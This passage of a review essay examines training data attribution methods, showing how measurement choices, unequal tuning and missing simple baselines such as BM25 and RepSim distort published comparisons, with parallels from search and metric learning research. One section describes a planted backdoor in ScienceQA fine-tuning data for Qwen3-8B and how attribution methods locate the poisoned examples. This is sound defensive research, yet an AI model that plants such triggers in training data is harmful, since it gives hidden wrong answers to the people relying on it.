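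where $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ are the original parameters and $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ the parameters after the intervention and training. If two methods estimate the same quantity and disagree, at least one is wrong. If they estimate different quantities, both may be right.

To show that the choices matter even without estimation error, Li and colleagues used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. This model has a single best solution, so they could calculate most effects almost exactly. They changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of training examples with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the comparison on a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10.

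| Choice that changes | Rankings compared | Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and log-odds of the right class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour | Loss and lead over the strongest other class | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit (the class's raw score) | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Intervention | Removal and an extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
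| Training process | One step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The first row is exactly 1 because the log-odds always rise when the loss falls. Using log-odds for the query therefore changes nothing. Yu and colleagues got large gains from log-odds because they used them for the training documents, where the correction differs between documents.

The last row compares what GradDot estimates with what an influence function estimates, and the two rankings are almost unrelated. The inverse Hessian included damping of 0.01, which makes an influence function more like GradDot, so the rankings would probably agree even less without it. The rankings agreed better at the top. On the logistic regression, 38% of the top-ranked examples were the same, compared with 5% by chance.

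### One run or the average of many

MAGIC is the clearest case of a method built for one quantity. With the seed fixed, the loss on a query is a deterministic function of the training example weights, and MAGIC differentiates that function. Its near-perfect scores, such as the LDS of 0.98 on GPT-2, come from runs that keep the same seed but leave out some of the data.

This test is harder for a method that aims to predict the average over seeds, because the one-seed ceiling limits even a perfect predictor of the average when the tester measures a single run. Vary and colleagues estimate that ceiling at 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. Since correlation is symmetric, a perfect predictor of that single run gets the same score when the tester uses the average instead. On CIFAR-10, each perfect predictor would then score 1 when tested on its own target and 0.48 when tested on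 the other's.

These figures are rough, because Vary and colleagues removed half the data and used different seeds in their CIFAR-10 runs. The figures may be quite different for two runs that share a seed and differ in 1% of their data. Still, the mismatch probably explains only part of MAGIC's lead. EK-FAC's 0.26 on GPT-2 is far below 0.85, which suggests that EK-FAC has large errors of its own.

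MAGIC's result on the fixed-seed test shows that researchers can calculate how a small change to the data affects one training run. The test can't show whether the same attribution scores would predict a run with another seed. Averaging the attribution scores over several seeds would estimate the average effect, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, but each added seed takes more compute.

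Which quantity matters depends on the user. A developer who wants to know why one released model gave a harmful answer needs the training data's effect on that run, while a developer choosing data for the next model needs the average effect across runs, since the next run will have a different seed.

### When only the final model is available

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't repeat its training, so neither quantity is measurable. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose measuring how sensitive the finished model is to each training example instead. Starting from the final parameters $\theta^f$, they train further with and without example $z_i$ and compare the results:

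$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[f\big(z_q,\, \theta^f + \Delta\theta(\mathcal{D} \setminus \{z_i\}, \xi)\big) - f\big(z_q,\, \theta^f + \Delta\theta(\mathcal{D}, \xi)\big)\Big]$$

$\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters during further training, and $\xi$ is the random order of the data. The comparison needs the run on the full data because a model that stopped training early would change with further training even if no data were removed.

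The right ranking can depend on how long the further training lasts. Suppose removing document A pulls the parameters with strength 1 in a steep direction, where the curvature is 1. Removing document B pulls with strength 0.1 in a flat direction, where the curvature is 0.01. The query responds equally to both directions. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, a pull $p$ in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ has moved the parameters by

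$$p \cdot \frac{1 - (1 - \eta\sigma)^t}{\sigma}$$

The table uses a learning rate of 0.1. The last two columns give the influence function's estimates with a damping of 1/(learning rate × steps), the value that SOURCE uses.

| Steps | Effect of A | Effect of B | Damped estimate for A | Damped estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
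| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6.3 | 0.99 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

Early in training, A matters ten times as much as B, which matches the ratio of their GradDot scores. By the end of training, B matters ten times as much as A, as the undamped influence function predicts. Each method is therefore right for a different amount of training.

Wei and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They tested eight methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and the film-review dataset SST-2. They left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time and averaged over 100 seeds. GradDot, GradCos and DataInf best matched the effects of short further training, but matched less well as training went on. Influence functions computed with conjugate gradient or LiSSA were steadier, though they never matched as well as GradDot at its best. TRAK did poorly with the single model available,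 although it does well on LDS when averaged over many models.

The test's design partly explains GradDot's early success, for the same reason as in the tail-patch test. The influence functions may also have had too little damping. Wei and colleagues used a damping value of 0.01 for conjugate gradient and LiSSA throughout, and noticed that the match improved with more damping. As the example shows, influence functions need much more damping to match short further training than long training, so no single value suits every point on the curve.

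On the two regression datasets, Wei and colleagues also retrained from scratch without each example. The gradient scores were nearly uncorrelated with the retraining results, even though several methods had matched further training well. Noise in leave-one-out retraining may explain part of the gap. They conclude that gradient methods are better suited to the final-model setting than to predicting retraining. The tabular results support this, but on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 the scores matched further training only weakly.

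### From response loss to answer margin

The choice of behaviour can also change which method performs best. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. They used each method to find the wrong labels by estimating which training images harmed the model on 5,000 correctly labelled images. They measured that harm by the loss, by the correct class's logit, and by that class's lead over the strongest other class (its margin). They then deleted the 10% of training images that looked most harmful and retrained the model.

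The detection scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, and random choice scores 0.20. The last three columns show the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Detection, loss | Detection, logit | Detection, margin | Accuracy, loss | Accuracy, logit | Accuracy, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDot | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| TracIn | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 | +1.1 | +3.2 | +2.2 |
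| LiSSA | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.59 | +1.4 | +0.1 | +2.2 |

A paper that used the loss would rank LiSSA best at detecting wrong labels and TracIn worst, while one that used the logit would rank TracIn best. LiSSA and TracIn swapped places at all five noise levels tested, but not on three other network designs, where TracIn led on all three measures. On two of those networks, LiSSA's scores were almost the same as GradDot's, so its Hessian correction probably had little effect there.

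Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions whose answers come with explanations. In 500 of 5,000 training examples, a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context and the response ended with the wrong letter. Another 500 had the trigger in a different context and kept the right answer. After fine-tuning, the language model Qwen3-8B gave the planted wrong answer 81% of the time when the trigger appeared in the first context.

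Each gradient method then had to find the poisoned examples using each of two measures. *Response loss* averages over every token of the response, including the explanation. *Answer margin* is how far the planted answer leads the strongest other choice. The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve, and random choice gets 0.105. RepSim uses neither measure, so its score is the same for both.

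| Method | Qwen, response loss | Qwen, answer margin | Gemma, response loss | Gemma, answer margin | Llama, response loss | Llama, answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.782 | 0.246 | 0.826 | 0.115 | 0.363 |
| GradDot | 0.092 | 0.180 | 0.095 | 0.296 | 0.121 | 0.387 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.184 | 0.097 | 0.256 | 0.125 | 0.399 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.207 | 0.098 | 0.223 | 0.130 | 0.393 |
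| RepSim | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.626 | 0.626 |

TracIn and RepSim are tied on Qwen and Gemma with response loss, but TracIn is far ahead on both with answer margin. RepSim leads on Llama with either measure. The scores come from three training seeds and some vary widely (RepSim's standard deviation on Qwen is 0.28), so small differences mean little. But every gradient method scored higher with answer margin than with response loss on every model, probably because response loss averages one wrong letter with a whole explanation that the poisoning left unchanged.

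Retraining Qwen supports this. Deleting the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest by answer margin cut the backdoor's success rate from 81% to 5%, the same rate as after deleting all the poisoned examples. When TracIn ranked examples by response loss instead, the rate fell only to 56% on average and varied widely between seeds. GradDot, TRAK and LESS found about a fifth of the poisoned examples by answer margin, twice as many as expected by chance. Deleting them barely weakened the backdoor, evidently because the 400 or so that remained were enough to teach it.

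Answer margin isn't always the better measure. In another experiment, some training examples had the right answer but an explanation from a different question. GradDot was much better at finding these examples when it used the loss on the explanation (0.596) than when it used answer margin (0.242).

A low score also does not always mean that a method failed. When Li and colleagues measured the logit of the correct answer instead of the planted one, TracIn's score for finding the poisoned examples fell from 0.872 to 0.061, well below chance. A good method should score low on this measure, because the poisoned examples make the correct answer less likely and so belong at the bottom of the ranking.

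The choice of behaviour also matters for simple baselines. Li and colleagues show that a gradient score has three parts:

$$\hat I(q,k) = -\,s_B(q)^{\top}\, K(q, x_k)\; s_\ell(z_k)$$

$K$ measures how similarly the model processes the query and the training input. $s_B$ describes how the measured behaviour depends on the model's outputs for the query, and $s_\ell$ describes how the training loss depends on its outputs for the training example. RepSim uses only a version of $K$. With the model's middle layers, adding $s_B$ and $s_\ell$ raised RepSim's score for finding wrong answers on Qwen from 0.100 to 0.984, higher than any gradient method. With the last layer, the score reached only 0.320. A comparison can therefore make this simple baseline look much weaker than necessary if only the gradient methods use information about which behaviour to explain.

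### Can a method be fitted to a metric?

Researchers can also start from a test and change a method until it scores well. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, found that this can favour choices that theory doesn't support. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they learn by predicting the noise $\epsilon$ that someone has added to a picture. Their training loss is the squared error of the prediction $\epsilon_\theta$, so TRAK should use the gradient of that error. Zheng and colleagues instead tried the gradient of the squared size of the prediction, which ignores the true noise:

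$$\nabla L_{\text{error}} = \mathbb{E}\big[2(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)^{\top} \nabla \epsilon_\theta\big], \qquad \nabla L_{\text{size}} = \mathbb{E}\big[2\,\epsilon_\theta^{\top} \nabla \epsilon_\theta\big]$$

On two classes of CIFAR-10, this raised the LDS for newly generated images from 0.16 to 0.26, even though the LDS still measured the ordinary training loss. They also tried mixtures of the two terms, and the one recommended on theoretical grounds did worst.

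One possible reason is that $\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon$ is small when the model has learned an image well, which makes the loss gradient small too. Cross-entropy causes a similar problem in language models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the new version keeps more of the information in $\nabla \epsilon_\theta$, but they don't claim to explain the result fully.

Two results suggest that picking the formula with the highest LDS did not simply fit the method to the benchmark. The same formula beat TRAK on the other image datasets, including faces and paintings. It also won a removal test that deleted each method's 1,000 top-ranked images, retrained the model, and generated the pictures again from the same random seeds. On the CIFAR-10 data, the median change in the pictures was 8.97 with the new method and 5.90 with TRAK.

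Part of the new method's lead depends on the checkpoint and the number of noise levels, though. TRAK did better with earlier checkpoints than with the final one, which Zheng and colleagues used by default. On one of the painting datasets, it roughly matched the new method with its best checkpoint and 1,000 noise levels per image. LDS and the removal test both measure the effect of retraining on less data, so the results don't show that the new formula would better predict the effect of further training.

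LDS results also depend on how much of the training data each subset keeps. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and the model answers correctly if it has seen either one. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. In a random half of the data, the other document is missing half the time, so including one of them raises accuracy by 0.5 on average. A method that correctly predicts zero for the full dataset will do badly on an LDS test that uses random halves.

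*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* treats these effects as points on a curve that gives an example's average effect when every other example is present with probability $t$. For each of the two documents, the effect is $1 - t$. LDS adds up fixed scores, which assumes that the curve is flat.

Assuming additivity reduces accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. In one task built to contain strong interactions, each query combined three arithmetic relations, and several groups of training data taught the same relation. An additive model fitted directly to 1,024 retraining results explained 33% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.57 between its predictions and the true outcomes. A tensor network, which can represent interactions, explained 93%. On a more ordinary fine-tuning task, the additive model explained 58% of the variance and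 a single tensor network explained 67%.

### How far do the methods agree?

Methods that estimate different quantities should often rank the same documents differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, external embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents with every method for each combination of model and dataset.

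Methods of different types mostly disagreed, and the rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Another analysis measured how accurately one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, with 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Between types, it exceeded 65% only for pairs of word-matching and embedding methods. The pattern was similar across models, so it doesn't seem specific to one of them.

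Schoenegger and Roth also found pairs of gradient methods whose rankings were almost uncorrelated, even though each could be predicted well from the other. They suggest that such methods agree on which of two documents matters more, and that this may explain why different types of method do about equally well on practical tasks. This explanation is doubtful because Kendall's tau, one of their correlation measures, is the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered differently. Their predictor uses only the difference between two scores, so it can do little more than keep the other method's order or reverse it. If one method exactly reverses the other's ranking, the predictor is still fully accurate. High predictability with almost no average correlation therefore suggests that the methods agreed on some queries and gave reversed orders on others.

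A simpler explanation for similar results on practical tasks is that different documents can be equally useful. When Jiao and colleagues selected pretraining data, BM25, RepSim and GradSim gave almost the same accuracy, but they may have selected different passages or measured different things. Schoenegger and Roth did not test accuracy, so their results can't show which type of method is correct, or whether several are correct for different questions.

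A ranking of methods is meaningful only if the paper states the behaviour it measured, how much data it removed or reweighted, and how it trained the model afterwards, including whether it fixed the seed or averaged over several. For example, another team can test the claim that "MAGIC best predicts the loss of a fine-tuned GPT-2 when 1% of the data is removed and the seed stays the same", but "MAGIC is the most accurate method" is too vague to check. The paper should also state which quantity each competitor was designed to estimate and test it on that quantity as well. If EK-FAC did badly only on the fixed-seed test, the cause would probably be that it was designed to estimate a different quantity. If it also did badly on the quantity it was designed for, the cause would be the method or its settings.

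## Why do weak comparisons get written and published?

Researchers may leave out a strong competing method, or run it badly, because they lack the compute or a working version of the code, think the method is irrelevant, or have little reason to make it look good. These reasons should lead to different gaps in the comparisons. A shortage of compute, for example, should mostly exclude methods that need a lot of it, while BM25 and RepSim would still be included.

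### What method papers compare

Three recent papers differ in how they treat competing methods. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) starts from training labels that carry no useful information about the query, changes them step by step into the real ones, and adds up each example's influence along the way. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn how much each group of parameters should count in a gradient method's scores.

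*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) proposes TID, a gradient method for image generators, and TIDE, a small network trained to reproduce TID's rankings without gradients. Competing methods include DAS and D-TRAK (Zheng and colleagues), which also use gradients, and MUCS, which makes the model unlearn a generated picture and checks which training pictures it then predicts worse.

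The table lists these papers with four others. The selection is varied but not random, so it can show how weak comparisons arise but not how often they do.

| Method | Claim in the abstract | Rival methods | Simple baselines | Rivals' settings | Repeats | Cost reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOURCE, Bae and colleagues | Better predictions than existing methods | TracIn, TRAK, EK-FAC | RepSim | EK-FAC with almost no damping | 5 to 100 models per subset | About 6 times EK-FAC |
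| MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom | Nearly optimal predictions | TRAK, EK-FAC | None | No damping or projection size given | All randomness fixed | 3 to 5 training runs per query |
| Bayesian influence function | State-of-the-art predictions of retraining | GradDot, TRAK, EK-FAC | None in the retraining tests | EK-FAC with almost no damping, TRAK with one checkpoint | 5 on images | Run times |
| Integrated Influence, Yang and colleagues | More reliable than existing methods | Influence function, TracIn, TRAK | None | Library versions, no tuning reported | 100 on synthetic data, none reported on real data | No run times |
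| Parameter weights, Li and colleagues | More accurate across diverse tasks | The same methods without weights | Random choice and image similarity, in two side tests | Five damping values tried | 95% intervals | Under a minute to learn the weights |
| InfoLoss and InfoGain, Tailor and colleagues | Competitive performance | GradDot, TRAK, EK-FAC | Random choice, RepSim | TRAK with one model, EK-FAC damping from a published rule | 5 seeds | Formulas, no run times |
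| TID and TIDE, Liu and colleagues | Matches or outperforms the state of the art | D-TRAK, DAS, MUCS | CLIP and DINO image similarity | Mostly published settings | 6 seeds | Run times and storage |

The same paper can be careful about one part of a comparison and careless about another. Bae and colleagues ran RepSim and repeated their tests many times, but gave EK-FAC almost no damping. Li and colleagues tuned the damping for every rival method that uses it, but left simple baselines out of their main tests. The papers that introduced TRAK and TrackStar did include simple baselines, and Chang and colleagues reported that BM25 beat TrackStar at finding statements of facts.

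One simple baseline can change how a result looks. In Tailor and colleagues' backdoor test, InfoLoss beat its closest rival, RepSim, by 1.5 percentage points. If they had left RepSim out, the lead would have been 94 points. The paper presents the result as a sign of the new approach's advantage over influence-based methods. That is true, but the table shows that RepSim, a much simpler method, has nearly the same advantage.

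Liu and colleagues included simple baselines in a retraining test, where it is harder for them to do well. They generated 20 pictures with an image model and used each method to pick the 2% of training images that mattered most for each picture. They deleted all the picked images, retrained the model, and generated the pictures again from the same random noise. The score measures how reliably one can distinguish the resulting changes from those caused by deleting random images, where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. CLIP and DINO are general image encoders, used here to find training images that look like each generated picture.

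| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

On the first two datasets, the image encoders did much worse than the best attribution methods. This is good evidence that those methods find more than visual similarity. On MS-COCO, however, DINO did as well as DAS and slightly better than D-TRAK. TIDE's lead over DINO was also small compared with the standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.03. Preparing the training images took 37 seconds with DINO and 38 hours with DAS.

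The comparison may slightly understate DINO's performance, because DINO often picked the same training images for several queries. This reduced the total number of images deleted. On MS-COCO, the deletions covered 30.4% of the training set for DINO and 32.1% for DAS.

### Cost and missing code

Compute limits some comparisons. Yang and colleagues report that the influence function ran out of memory on CIFAR-10, and Jiao and colleagues didn't run EK-FAC on their 8-billion-parameter model. But compute can't explain why a paper omits a simple baseline. DINO took 37 seconds, and in the CATT experiments BM25 took seconds on an ordinary processor.

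Limited compute also doesn't explain the missing comparisons in *Integrated Influence*. To measure LDS on 5,000 handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues trained 5,000 models on random subsets. Their method scored 0.164, TracIn 0.138, TRAK 0.112 and the influence function 0.104. Once they had these models, they could have tried other damping values for the influence function, or added RepSim, with little extra compute.

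Tuning the damping might have mattered. Yang and colleagues computed the influence function with conjugate gradient, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, changing the damping tripled that method's LDS. An increase of about 60% would have been enough to match the competing method in Yang and colleagues' comparison. But they don't report the damping they used, so it may already have been close to the best value.

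The same paper leaves out how much compute its own method needs. For each query, the method first trains the model to forget that query, which took five passes through the data in the digit experiment, compared with 50 for normal training. For 1,000 test images, this step alone would take about as much compute as 100 normal training runs, while TracIn and TRAK can reuse most of their work across queries. Readers can't judge from the LDS scores alone whether the improvement justifies the extra compute.

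Missing code is a documented cause of at least one weak comparison, in which Bae and colleagues left TRAK out of a language-modelling test. Even when code is public, researchers may have to change it. D-TRAK and DAS were developed for one type of diffusion model, and Liu and colleagues had to adapt both to another.

Missing code doesn't explain every weak comparison. Yang and colleagues compared their method with three others, all from the public library dattri. The newest of the three was TRAK, from 2023, although another library, Kronfluence, already offered EK-FAC. Missing code can't explain the absence of simple baselines either, since computing the similarity of two stored vectors takes only a few lines.

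### Why the new method gets more attention

Researchers usually know the settings of their own method better than those of competing methods. Tailor and colleagues tuned the noise setting of their methods on held-out data, trying values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ with three repeats each. They set EK-FAC's damping value using a rule from its original paper and ran TRAK with one model instead of several. Both choices are defensible, but only the new methods were tuned for these tests.

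Li and colleagues tried five damping values for the ordinary methods. The versions with learned weights had two further settings with ten possible values each, for up to 100 combinations. One of these settings, the number of top-ranked training examples that the method treats as correct while it learns, can change the results a lot. On a set of Pokémon pictures, TracIn had an LDS of 9.3% without learned weights and 11.8% with them at the best setting, but only 6.2% when the method learned from the top 100 examples.

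The paper uses separate data for learning the weights and for evaluation, but its list of datasets includes no third set for choosing among the 100 combinations. If the researchers chose among them by evaluation score, the reported gains would be somewhat too large. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole improvement on GPT-2, where the weights raised EK-FAC's LDS from 15.1% to 18.3%, with 95% intervals of about ±1 percentage point.

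A rival method can also score lower because nobody gives it an improvement that would work for it too. TID adds the same random noise to the query and to every training image before it compares them. When Liu and colleagues used different noise for each image, TID's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.835 to 0.758, about the same as DAS's 0.762. DAS uses different noise for each image, so a version with shared noise might have come closer to TID, although other parts of TID also contribute to its score.

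Weak comparisons don't require bad faith. Researchers who have worked on a method for months will notice when it performs oddly and look for the reason. They don't look as hard when a rival method scores poorly, because they expect it to. This is an inference about motives, but the unequal tuning is documented.

### Every paper has its own test

The seven papers in the table use very different tests, so researchers can't copy a competing method's score from its original paper, where the people who knew the method best ran it. They have to run the method themselves and deal with problems with code and tuning.

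Having many tests also lets researchers look for one that suits their method, or report several and emphasise the best. Published papers rarely include failed tests, so it's hard to tell whether this happened. Liu and colleagues took their test from the paper that introduced MUCS, which shares an author with theirs. This could favour methods developed by the same group, but it didn't guarantee that their new method would win, since MUCS had the highest score on CIFAR-10.

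Some researchers report a test that favours rival methods. Tailor and colleagues say that influence functions directly target the effect measured by the removal test, while their own methods do so only indirectly. They included the test because it "has become standard in the attribution literature". On the language task, the influence-function method EK-FAC did best when few examples were deleted. Convention can lead researchers to publish results that make their own method look worse, so they could also come to report simple baselines if reviewers and readers expected them.

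### Do reviewers reward a winning row?

A common explanation is that reviewers prefer papers whose method has the best number in every column, which gives authors little reason to add a rival that might score higher. The abstract of the Bayesian influence function paper went from "comparable" to "state-of-the-art" between the workshop and the conference, which is the kind of change this incentive could cause. But nobody has shown that reviewers caused it, and none of the seven papers contains evidence of how reviewers chose.

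Limited evidence suggests that reviewers can also improve a comparison. An appendix to the parameter-weighting paper tests whether the method still works when random noise corrupts the scores it learns from. Li and colleagues connect the result to an argument in their written reply to reviewers, who had apparently questioned the method's reliance on imperfect scores. If so, a reviewer who asked for a comparison with RepSim or BM25 would probably get it too, since it would take far less work than the noise test.

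Reporting small leads as successes is a more visible sign that winning matters. When Yang and colleagues used self-influence to look for 100 wrong labels among 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, their method had an area under the ROC curve of 0.736, compared with 0.728 for TRAK. The area is the chance that a wrongly labelled image ranks above a correctly labelled one. With so few wrong labels, each score has a standard error of about 0.03, although the error of the difference is smaller because both methods ranked the same images. Yang and colleagues say the methods performed similarly, but they still report that theirs scored highest, and their abstract and conclusion count this test among the method's successes.

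### Does a simple baseline answer a different question?

Researchers may leave out RepSim because it measures similarity and they want to measure causes. Bae and colleagues make this objection to similarity methods, and Liu and colleagues note that visual similarity doesn't necessarily capture influence, but both teams still ran a similarity baseline. They were right to, because whether similar examples are also influential depends on the data and the model. In the diffusion experiments, similar paintings were mostly not influential, but on MS-COCO similarity found influential images about as well as DAS did.

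The same experiments show that looking at the top results isn't enough to compare methods. For a generated picture of a skateboarder, every method ranked skateboarding scenes first, even the methods that did much worse on the retraining tests overall. If a paper shows only a few sensible examples from its own method, readers can't tell whether DINO would have found equally sensible ones.

### When a narrow comparison is fair

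Some papers have good reasons to compare only closely related methods. LoRIF, by Li and colleagues, addresses two problems that grow as researchers store more numbers for each example's gradient. Loading the gradients from disk takes up most of the query time, and the memory needed for the approximate inverse Hessian grows with the square of the number stored per example. The abstract reports up to 20 times less storage and faster queries than LoGRA, with equal or better quality. LoGRA is the right baseline for that claim because BM25's score would not measure how much information the compression loses.

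The parameter-weighting paper adds weights to existing methods, so the best control is the same method without the weights. Li and colleagues ran that control for TracIn, TRAK, LoGRA and EK-FAC on GPT-2, and the weights improved all four. This supports the claim that the weights help, whether or not the weighted methods beat RepSim.

A method that estimates causes also doesn't have to beat a search engine at retrieval. After Yu and colleagues' changes, EK-FAC still lost to BM25 at retrieval on FTRACE but won the retraining test, so it would be unreasonable to reject it as a way of finding causes.

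This defence fails when the claim is broader than the comparison. In its abstract, LoRIF also claims to make gradient-based attribution "practical at frontier scale". Someone deciding whether to use it at all needs to know how it compares with methods that were already practical. In the diffusion experiments, DAS stored 3.3 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 and DINO stored 0.15. A twentyfold reduction would only have brought DAS's storage down to about the same size as DINO's, so the choice between them would still depend on accuracy.

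The defence also fails if the paper leaves out the strongest methods in the family. Yang and colleagues compare their method only with gradient methods, which would be reasonable for a paper about improving influence functions. But the comparison omits EK-FAC and SOURCE, so it doesn't show that the new method is the best of its kind.

Finally, a paper that presents retrieval as evidence can't also use the causal defence. If its main result is that the method finds planted or marked documents, it needs to check whether a simpler method finds them too. In a test with pictures that combined a subject, a style and a background, Li and colleagues measured what percentage of the top ten training images shared one of these with the query. D-TRAK without weights scored 96%, compared with 38% for an image-similarity baseline. That baseline took little work, and it makes the result much more convincing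 because it shows that general visual similarity would not have been enough.

### What happened in other fields

Researchers in other fields have measured the effect of weak baselines more systematically. The longest record comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines. Researchers in that field have used shared collections of documents and queries since the early 1990s through TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency.

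*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the results that papers at two leading conferences had reported on several TREC collections between 1998 and 2008. The papers reported dozens of improvements, many of them statistically significant, but the best scores showed little sign of rising. The baselines were often worse than the median system from the original TREC evaluation, and only a handful of the new results beat the best original system. A paper could therefore report a real improvement over its baseline without improving on systems from years earlier.

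They proposed regular comparisons over time and set up an online database of results to support them. But ten years later, in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) reviewed papers that used a TREC collection called Robust04 and again found no upward trend in the results. The best result was about ten years old, and no recent neural method came close to it. They also applied five neural models to the output of a strong traditional system, and only one improved it significantly.

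Weak baselines persisted in search research even though researchers had shared collections and a public record of strong results, and could test a ranking without retraining any models. Tests that need less compute and better code would help attribution research, but this history suggests they probably wouldn't solve the problem unless authors and reviewers also changed what they expected of comparisons.

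Jimmy Lin, who co-authored the 2019 review and had criticised the "neural hype" in an earlier essay, published a recantation later that year. By then, ranking methods based on BERT, a pretrained language model, had clearly beaten the strong traditional systems. The demand for better baselines made it easier to recognise that neural search had succeeded.

In metric learning, models learn to place similar images close together. Published papers had claimed up to about twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retrained old and new methods with the same network, tuned each with an automated search, and averaged the results over repeated runs. Under these conditions, methods from 2006 and 2019 performed about equally well. Many of the earlier papers had given the new method a larger network than its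 rivals, or picked settings by looking at the test set.

That study is the closest parallel to attribution, because much of the apparent progress came from unequal treatment of well-known methods. It shows that a whole sequence of papers can report gains that mostly disappear when someone tunes all the methods the same way. It doesn't show that progress in attribution is equally illusory. MAGIC's lead on fixed-seed tests, for instance, is too large for tuning to explain.

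*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) measures how often weak baselines are used in another field. It reviews papers that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids and claimed to beat a standard numerical method. It counts a comparison as fair only if the two methods were equally accurate or took equally long, and the numerical method was efficient for the problem. Of 76 papers, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that researchers under-report negative results, and called for changes in research culture and incentives.

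The 79% figure can't be applied to attribution. Numerical analysts have had decades to develop fast solvers that machine-learning researchers may not know about, while the strongest simple baselines in attribution are familiar tools such as BM25. The review still supports the incentive explanation, since a preference for positive results would produce both weak baselines and unreported failures. Nobody has done a similar review of attribution papers.

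The closest parallel to testing attribution with BM25 comes from membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built a "blind" attack, which works without using the model, for each of eight published test datasets. On every dataset, the blind attack beat the best published attacks that use the model.

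The blind attacks worked because the texts inside and outside the training data differed in obvious ways. If the outside texts are newer, for example, a program can do well by looking for recent dates. A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect what a model has learned. Das and colleagues recommended collections whose creators had split the texts at random, so that the two groups don't differ systematically.

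In their case the simple baseline exposed a fault in the test rather than in the methods. The same can happen in attribution, as when BM25's perfect scores in CATT revealed a shortcut in the dataset. If a paper omits BM25 from such a test, readers can't see the shortcut or how well BM25 competes with the other methods.

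## What would a shared evaluation standard contain, and what would it change?

Researchers have already built several shared tools for testing attribution methods. Each standardises part of a comparison, such as the code for the methods being compared or the data they run on, and users decide the rest.

### What the existing tools standardise

dattri provides common code and ready-made tests. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A Library for Efficient Data Attribution*, and version 0.3.0 offers 16 methods, including EK-FAC, TRAK and TracIn. It also has seven benchmark settings with trained models and stored retraining results. The largest model is GPT-2, and no setting has more than 5,000 training examples.

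With shared code, one correction reaches every later user. For example, TRAIS Lab, the university group that develops dattri, lists a correction to KNN-Shapley, a nearest-neighbour method, in its release notes.

But researchers still choose which methods to run. When Yang and colleagues tested Integrated Influence in 2025, they took all three rival methods from dattri but left out EK-FAC, which TRAIS Lab's *dattri* page had listed since October 2024. On the same page, TRAIS Lab said it planned to add a filter based on TF-IDF, a word-matching formula related to BM25. Two years later, dattri had gained four methods and one benchmark setting, but the filter was still only planned and the library offered neither BM25 nor RepSim.

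Papers should name the methods they compare, because a claim that attribution beats the baselines can depend on whether RepSim is counted as attribution or as a baseline. RepSim looks for training examples that the model treats as similar to the query. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a page in the documentation for quanda, counts this as one kind of attribution. Quanda is a toolkit of evaluation metrics that Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues released in 2024. Jiao and colleagues instead class RepSim as a "non-attribution baseline".

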